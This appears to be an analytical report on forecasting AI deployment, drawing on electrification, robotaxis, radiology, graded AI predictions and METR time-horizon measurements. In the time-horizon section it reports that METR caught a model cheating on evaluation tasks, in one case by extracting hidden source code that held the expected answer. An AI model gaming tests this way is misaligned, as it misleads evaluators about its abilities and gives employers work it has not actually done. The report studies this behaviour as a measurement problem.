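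*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although they have caught up in mobile networks. The estimates measure use relative to rich countries, so they don't show whether firms in those countries now absorb new tools faster than they did in Edison's time, which is what a forecaster of operational deployment would most like to know.

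### The argument that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even technologies as transformative as electricity as "normal", and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between AI methods, such as large language models, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve suddenly. Applications take longer, because a product has to be reliable in situations that no benchmark covers. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may also have to learn what works in each industry, or even each firm, by trying it there. Adoption takes longer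 still if it requires new habits, job descriptions or laws. Narayanan and Kapoor think these delays would remain even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models are harder to test, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often require extensive evidence before allowing a product to be used.

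One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a medical records company. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its successes in testing were cases that doctors had already spotted. This is a good argument for caution but an odd example of slow diffusion, because the tool lacked the capability it was supposed to have and hospitals started using it anyway.

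A September 2025 guide in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that giving people access to a capability is very different from getting them to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The guide concedes that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster".

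The example also works against them. The same guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically. Users didn't need to learn anything new because OpenAI made the change for everyone at once, whereas an electrical company could not have rearranged all its customers' factories overnight.

### The argument that AI will spread quickly

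The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that they look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can already consult a chatbot on their phones and laptops without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

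It also argues that AI is easy to fit into existing work because it is general and behaves somewhat like a person. A lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. As the systems improve, they could do more of the work of installing themselves and eventually help to overcome bureaucratic delays. The group concedes that factories and robots present more barriers. But its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies face few obstacles to using their own models.

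The two sides interpret the evidence on doctors very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. More doctors will say yes when asked whether they have ever consulted ChatGPT than when asked about a specific regular use. Neither question measures how often AI changed what the doctor did.

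The reply is convincing about access and internal deployment. Whether AI will install itself, as the reply also claims, depends on what causes the delay. Redesigning a factory in 1915 required engineers to work out a new layout, and a capable AI system could shorten that work considerably. But the owner also had to write off a usable building and pay for another, and better engineering advice would not have removed that expense. Similarly, an agent might connect itself to a hospital's records in an afternoon and then wait two years for a clinical trial. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the important limits to be external ones like these. Their opponents expect a sufficiently capable system to get around many of them, and no past technology can be used to test that.

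Slow diffusion would limit only the effects that require many people to change how they work. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) explains that proponents of the "normal technology" view rely on slow diffusion for their argument about jobs, but make a different argument about misuse.

### Self-driving cars

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In August 2016 Ford promised to have large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride services in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

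In October 2020, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened a service to the public in suburban Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. That was about eight years after Brin's prediction, an overrun of roughly 60%. About a fifth of IT projects do as badly. The promises about scale were missed by much more. Ford never launched its car and shut down the company developing the technology in 2022. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

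Waymo has since grown quickly. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is real deployment, but people in most of the country still couldn't order one of its cars.

Rare failures were the main cause of the delay. Cars could handle ordinary traffic years before anyone could safely remove the driver, which a 2025 Prospect article on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument attributes to the many unusual situations that arise on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers had to collect experience gradually. Each improvement let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data for the next improvement, but safety limited how much each round could expand. The process took over two decades, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

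The AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow pace of driverless cars reflects how inefficiently current systems learn from data. That may be true of learning, but a company also has to show that its cars are safe, however efficiently they learn. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a driverless car does no worse, a developer would need about 250 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate). A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 50 years to cover that distance, and 2,500 cars would take two. Developers can get evidence sooner from minor crashes, which are much more common.

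Regulation was a secondary cause of delay, and regulators mostly acted in response to failures. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had just hit, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. A single accident can end a robotaxi programme, so the remaining companies have good reason to expand one city at a time.

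### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, by 2021, though he added that it might take ten. Narayanan uses the remark as a case study in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Radiologists' use of AI grew more slowly. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents said they used AI tools, up from 20% in 2018. People who answer such surveys are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and a radiologist who uses one tool for one type of scan counts as a user.

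Meanwhile, hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 55% more of them in 2025 than when Hinton spoke. American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology that year. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

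His remark combined a capability forecast with advice about jobs, and the employment figures are a poor test of the capability forecast. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool that makes workers more productive can raise employment if demand for their output grows enough. If faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, a hospital could use AI on every image and still need more radiologists.

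Narayanan says that radiology's projected growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified skill at which radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. This probably understates the role of AI's limited capabilities. Most of the authorised products detect one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is on the scan, compare it with earlier scans and discuss it with other doctors. A tool that flags possible strokes saves little labour if someone still has to read the whole image.

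For a system that could read the whole image, regulation, liability and the redesign of work would matter more. A regulator would have to approve its use without a doctor, an insurer would have to cover its mistakes, and the hospital would have to decide who discusses the image with the surgeon. A self-driving company usually runs the service as well as making the system, so it can settle many of these questions itself, while a company that sells software to hospitals has to persuade the regulator, the insurer and the hospital.

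### Why programmers adopted AI sooner than doctors

Coding assistants spread much faster than diagnostic tools. GitHub Copilot, the first to become popular, went on general sale in June 2022. In a 2024 Stack Overflow survey of programmers, cited by the AI Futures Project, 62% already used AI to help them code. That same year, 12% of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for second opinions.

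The comparison is inexact because people who answer a survey on a programming website may be unusually keen on new tools. But the gap is large, and the causes of delay in the other cases help explain it. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, whereas a wrong diagnosis may not be apparent for months. No regulator has to approve a coding assistant. A team can also adopt one without reorganising, because it works inside software that programmers already use and a person remains responsible for the result. Adoption without reorganising becomes harder when an agent writes more code than anyone has time to check.

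Bengio and colleagues list similar obstacles for AI in general: institutional and organisational friction, cost, and the work of integrating AI with existing systems. They also report that people have adopted AI faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that comparison because a computer was expensive to buy and many people who try AI use it rarely. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

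### What a few famous cases cannot show

Electrification, self-driving cars and radiology often come up in arguments about AI partly because they were slow. Nobody cites predictions about machine translation as a warning, although language models have made translation products almost trivial to build. Someone could instead pick coding assistants and chatbots to argue that deployment is fast, but cases chosen because they were slow or fast don't give the odds for a new case.

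There are also too few cases to calculate an uplift. The figures for electrification measure shares of horsepower, those for self-driving cars measure numbers of rides, and those for radiology measure products and jobs, so an average of the three delays would have no clear meaning.

Self-driving cars and the early radiology tools were also built for one job each. Their developers had to collect data, test the system and find customers for that job alone. Developers can apply a general-purpose model to a new occupation by giving it instructions and access to the right software, so they may not have to repeat some of that work. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect them to repeat much of it in every sector. Cases involving narrow systems can't show whether they are right.

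The cases are more useful for identifying what might delay a particular use of AI. Developers of an agent that reconciles invoices have few rare, fatal failures to rule out, but a company may have to reorganise its accounts department before the agent saves money. For an agent that prescribes drugs, a forecaster should allow time for trials, regulators and insurers, even if the model is ready today.

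## How dated predictions about AI have turned out

Past predictions about AI are a closer reference class for a company's predicted date than factories or driverless cars, because they concern the same technology and often the same companies. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts were closer, but their forecasts were still too slow. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the leaders of AI companies.

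These forecasts concern different milestones. A benchmark score is evidence that a capability exists, and revenue is evidence that somebody is paying for it, but neither shows whether the economy produces more as a result.

| Type | What they forecast | Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters and AI experts, 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% likely | Happened in July 2025 |
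| Capability | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Capability | FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents, around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Capability | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), end of 2025 | Same survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Capability | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | Same survey | 60% | 72.6% |
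| Capability | Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | Same survey | 62% | 82% |
| Capability | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
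| Adoption | Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, end of 2025 | Same survey of 421 | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | Superforecasters, 2025 or 2026 | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Economy | Large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | None | None, according to Todd |

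### Capabilities

The oldest of these forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in 2022. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models reached scores on three benchmarks that superforecasters had considered 7% to 20% likely and AI experts 21% to 44% likely. With the Mathematical Olympiad included, superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

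The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the experts' median was 600,000 tonnes. The actual figure was 10,000 tonnes. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Both technologies need investors, sites and plants before tonnages or prices change, whereas a benchmark score needs only a model and a test. A forecaster can therefore underestimate how fast AI capabilities improve while overestimating how fast physical infrastructure gets built.

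Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over 2025. Most had heard about the survey from an AI newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. This bullish group's forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath and somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified. Its only large miss on a benchmark was Cybench, where its forecast was too low. Some respondents had expected low scores because they thought the tasks were hard, and others because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking.

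Those respondents expected models to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Months later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of his fellow members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute uses LEAP to regularly survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

Todd blames two mistakes. He set many of his forecasts about halfway between the trend before 2024 and the faster trend since, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model at 10% that takes another such step reaches 20%, not 12%.

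The two FrontierMath figures for 2026 are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major update, released in June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Todd's forecast was for the old version, and correcting a faulty problem can raise scores. But models had already reached about 40% on the old version by the end of 2025, a year before his deadline, so he predicted progress that was too slow on either version.

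The time horizon forecast failed even faster. An 80% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that an AI system completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest horizon by the end of 2026, from a LEAP survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

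Todd counts this as most people's year-end forecast coming true in April, though it passed only the public's median and fell just short of the other two. The experts had expected the horizon to grow by 1.9 hours over the rest of the year, and it grew by 1.6 hours within three weeks. Part of their error was about what already existed, because outsiders forecast from published results and a developer may already have something better.

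In mathematics, the median forecast in the December 2024 survey was decades too late. It had AI solving an open problem of the order of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of it happening by December 2027 at 7%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and said its AI agents had found it (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

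### Revenue and use

Revenue forecasts were also too low, even from people who were right about benchmarks. The 421 respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning almost twice that.

Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave the companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect predicted 3.4-fold growth. From the correct starting point, that growth would have given nearly $22 billion, which removes about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

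Insiders may have overestimated AI revenue, the opposite of the superforecasters' mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report from October 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Todd also thinks he may have overcorrected, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

Revenue is a loose measure of operational deployment because it includes consumer subscriptions and companies' spending on trials that never lead to deployment. The share of work tasks done with AI is a better measure. It was 5.7%, which was more than 40% higher than most forecasters expected but still low. LEAP's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030, so they were forecasting rapid growth.

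### The economy and society

In early 2025 Todd wrote that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most forecasters agreed, and he finds they were right about GDP and employment.

This kind of economic forecast is easy to get right over 18 months. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a rule that predicted no change. The result is more informative alongside the capability forecasts, because capabilities arrived much earlier than forecast while the economy stayed roughly where forecasters expected. So far, the gap between AI capabilities and economic change has been wider than the forecasts implied.

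Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect powerful AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports him, although revenue may be a counterexample.

Predictions about how society would react were often too dramatic. The 421 respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar pattern in Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then act as agents. He also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps.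 The surge was smaller than he had feared, and the split didn't happen.

### What company leaders said

Company leaders made their dated predictions in speeches, interviews and blog posts, usually without saying what would count as success. Four of these predictions have now reached their deadlines.

In January 2025, Altman claimed that agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Two anonymous scorekeepers disagree about this claim. intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives it 4 out of 10, because agents existed but had not changed output at scale. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. Agents had joined the workforce at AI companies by the end of 2025, but the claim about output was early. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that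 coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", but that describes only one occupation and does not show a change in companies' output.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025: "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, rates this as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects line count as a measure. That is a little harsh, since a percentage of code needs a unit and lines are the obvious one. A reader of the review also questioned what Amodei had meant.

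If Amodei meant his own company, he may not have been far off. In *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June 2026 that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, had written no code by hand for eight months. That means Cherny stopped in about October 2025, seven months after Amodei spoke. The head of a coding product is about the earliest adopter possible, so his case can't establish the share of code written by AI at Anthropic, let alone among programmers everywhere. But it fits a pattern in which such claims come true first inside the company that makes them.

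Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, predicted one billion AI agents by the end of fiscal 2026. A later edition of intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) dates this prediction to December 2025 and concludes that the agents did not appear. The date is doubtful, because Salesforce's fiscal 2026 ended in January 2026, which would have left at most two months to reach a billion agents. By October 2025, Benioff had conceded that companies were adopting AI more slowly than consumers, as Fortune (2025) reported. A count of agents is also a poor target, since a company can create any number of them that do very little.

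Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did best. He thought it likely that we would see "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". Todd dates the forecast to July 2025 and says the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". If the test is solving a Millennium Prize problem, AI passed it about two months after Schmidt's one-year deadline.

The leader who forecast a capability was nearly right, but the three who forecast the use of agents expected it too soon, at least outside the AI companies. Four claims are too few to prove a rule, but they are consistent with the wider record.

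Unresolved predictions have the same wording problem. Anthropic expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what would make that prediction true or false before arguing that it was unlikely to come true.

### Which predictions get a score

AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had been settled, and only one of those (20%) had come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades all of them the next. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The report grades its own predictions, which may inflate its score. But much of the difference between the two rates probably comes from the Ledger's choice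 of claims, because the predictions people remember tend to be extreme.

The Ledger's results also depend on its grading criteria. It counts Hinton's prediction about radiologists as one of four misses, grading it by radiologists' employment rather than by what deep learning could do.

Marking predictions only as right or wrong also hides how far off they were. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this as false. AI solved one about nine months after McLau's deadline and about 28 years before the median researcher in that December's survey expected. Anyone who had planned around McLau's date would have been much better prepared than someone who had planned around the survey's.

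A subtler selection effect makes outside forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. If a forecast says AI will reach a milestone in 2054, it can be shown to be too late as soon as AI reaches that milestone, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2054. In October 2026, Todd could already score the year-end forecasts that AI had beaten, but not those it might still miss, including his own revenue forecast. The survey of 421 people avoids this problem because it scored every benchmark at a fixed date, and it found much smaller errors on benchmarks. However, its respondents were unusually bullish, so it is not a fair test of forecasters in general.

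### A multiplier of one to three

Todd writes that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, anyone who assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". This rule of thumb multiplies the stated time by one to three, an uplift of 0% to 200%.

He describes the leaders as only a little too optimistic, which is fair if their error is measured in months, but the error is large as a ratio. If a leader's claim needed the full multiplier, its delay would rank with those of the worst one in 20 projects, by the rough estimate from IT records.

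If Altman's prediction takes one to three times as long as he forecast, agents should materially change companies' output sometime between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. The same multiplier turns Amodei's three to six months into three to 18, ending in September 2026. Cherny's seven months fall well within that range. Sergey Brin's forecast for self-driving cars also fits the multiplier, since it took about eight years instead of five.

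The rule is less useful for distant dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Amodei also said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. If his deadline is the end of 2027, a multiplier of up to three moves it to as late as the end of 2033. But stretching six months to 18 also adds one year, and adding one year to his deadline gives the end of 2028. We can't determine from short-range claims whether to multiply or add, and the two results are five years apart.

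Todd also arrived at the rule after seeing the outcomes, so it hasn't yet been tested on new claims. The rule gives a range but no probabilities. To set an uplift as a transport planner would, a forecaster needs to know what share of claims came true within twice the stated time and what share within three times. A handful of loosely worded claims isn't enough to estimate those shares.

### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

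*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is easier to score because it gives many figures for specific dates. It describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until AI far exceeds human ability.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, though the figure depended on how they averaged. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They raised the overall estimate to about 75% in July as more data arrived, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised it again in August, to between 70% and 90%.

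Dividing one by the pace gives a multiplier of about 1.1 to 1.4, so an event that the scenario places 20 months after publication would take 22 to 29 months. This is a smaller correction than Todd's rule for company leaders, even though many people considered the scenario extreme.

The authors graded their own work, but an outside check reached a similar conclusion. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that in the autumn of 2025, roughly six months after the scenario's publication, events were about one month behind it, or at a little over 80% of the predicted pace.

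AI 2027's authors should have expected some delay, even if their forecasts were perfect. They chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median because the technology could arrive decades after that year but only slightly before it.

The average also hides large differences. The scenario has the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It has China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but Nardo points out that they still compete independently.

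AI's contribution to research, the quantity that matters most to the scenario, may since have moved ahead of what it predicted. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if this is right, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario in November 2026. The wide range makes the five-month figure very uncertain. But a fixed multiplier assumes a constant pace, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' estimates have risen at every update in 2026.

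### Many misses from a few surprises

Many of the benchmark forecasts probably failed for the same reason, the arrival of reasoning models, so they should not be counted as a dozen independent tests. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, finds that the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A forecaster who expected the midpoint, 10 points a year, would have predicted about 70% of the actual pace and been too low on mathematics, programming and computer use at the same time.

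The revenue forecasts overlap in the same way, since they mostly cover the same two companies. The leaders' claims about agents also depend on the same outcome. If agents had become reliable enough for ordinary offices in the summer of 2025, Altman's and Benioff's predictions would both look much more accurate.

Nearly all of this record comes from four years in which progress was fast and then accelerated. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as the forecasters' combined judgment. This approach has worked well while the trend has held or steepened. Cautious forecasts turned out to be too late, but if the trend flattens, most forecasts that rely on it will be too early.

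Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two is also a poor guide to whose later dates are right. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median date for an advanced AI system in the same tournament was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Similarly, among Epoch AI's 421 respondents, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 benchmarks as those who expected it later.

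## Trials of AI agents on real work

A coding agent passes a problem on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified if its changes to a program satisfy a set of automatic tests. The program's maintainers also care whether the new code is readable and follows the project's conventions. When METR had maintainers review changes that passed the tests, the maintainers rejected half of the changes, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

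At that rate, the 80.9% that models scored at the end of 2025 would mean usable solutions to only about 40% of the problems. The newest agents may do better, but an accurate benchmark score can still be far higher than the share of work people would accept.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some reasons for the gap. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, and a computer can mark the answers. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge, and goals that no program can score. In METR's tests, agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, although they improved about as fast on both.

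### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take people. The main version is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time, and another version uses 80%. The agent typically finishes these tasks several times faster than a person.

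The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, *tdko's Shortform* quotes METR figures that give GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025).

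GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The table below gives more recent values. The values for the two Opus models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last value comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information.

| Measured | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 110 minutes |
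| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to over 270 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how cheating is scored. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant for forecasting deployment, because an employer gains little from an agent that cheats instead of doing the task.

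Long horizons are also uncertain because METR had few long tasks. The version of the test introduced in January (METR, 2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the test with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026), so the last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others.

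The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days (about four months), and Faisal reports 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

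Some doublings of the AI time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

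The curve gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks have to be before an agent is dependable. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the odds of success quadruple each time a task gets five times shorter. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours would then complete:

- 50% of tasks that take a person 40 hours.
- 80% of tasks that take 8 hours.
- 94% of tasks that take about an hour and a half.
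- 98.5% of tasks that take about 20 minutes.

The last two lines extrapolate beyond what METR has measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of part of the deployment lag. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fivefold increase takes about eight months. For tasks of a given length, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time should arrive about eight months after one that succeeds half the time, and one that succeeds 94% of the time about 17 months after. At the older doubling time of seven months, the delays would be 16 and 33 months. A company that announces a deployment date based on a successful demonstration could be early by this much even if progress continues exactly as it expects.

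### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. Over 20 independent steps, its chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To complete 80% of such jobs, it would have to get 98.9% of the steps right.

Agents can also correct their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 5% of its steps but notices and repairs 80% of those errors, only 1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of completing a 20-step job is then 0.99^20, or about 82%, compared with about 36% if it repaired none.

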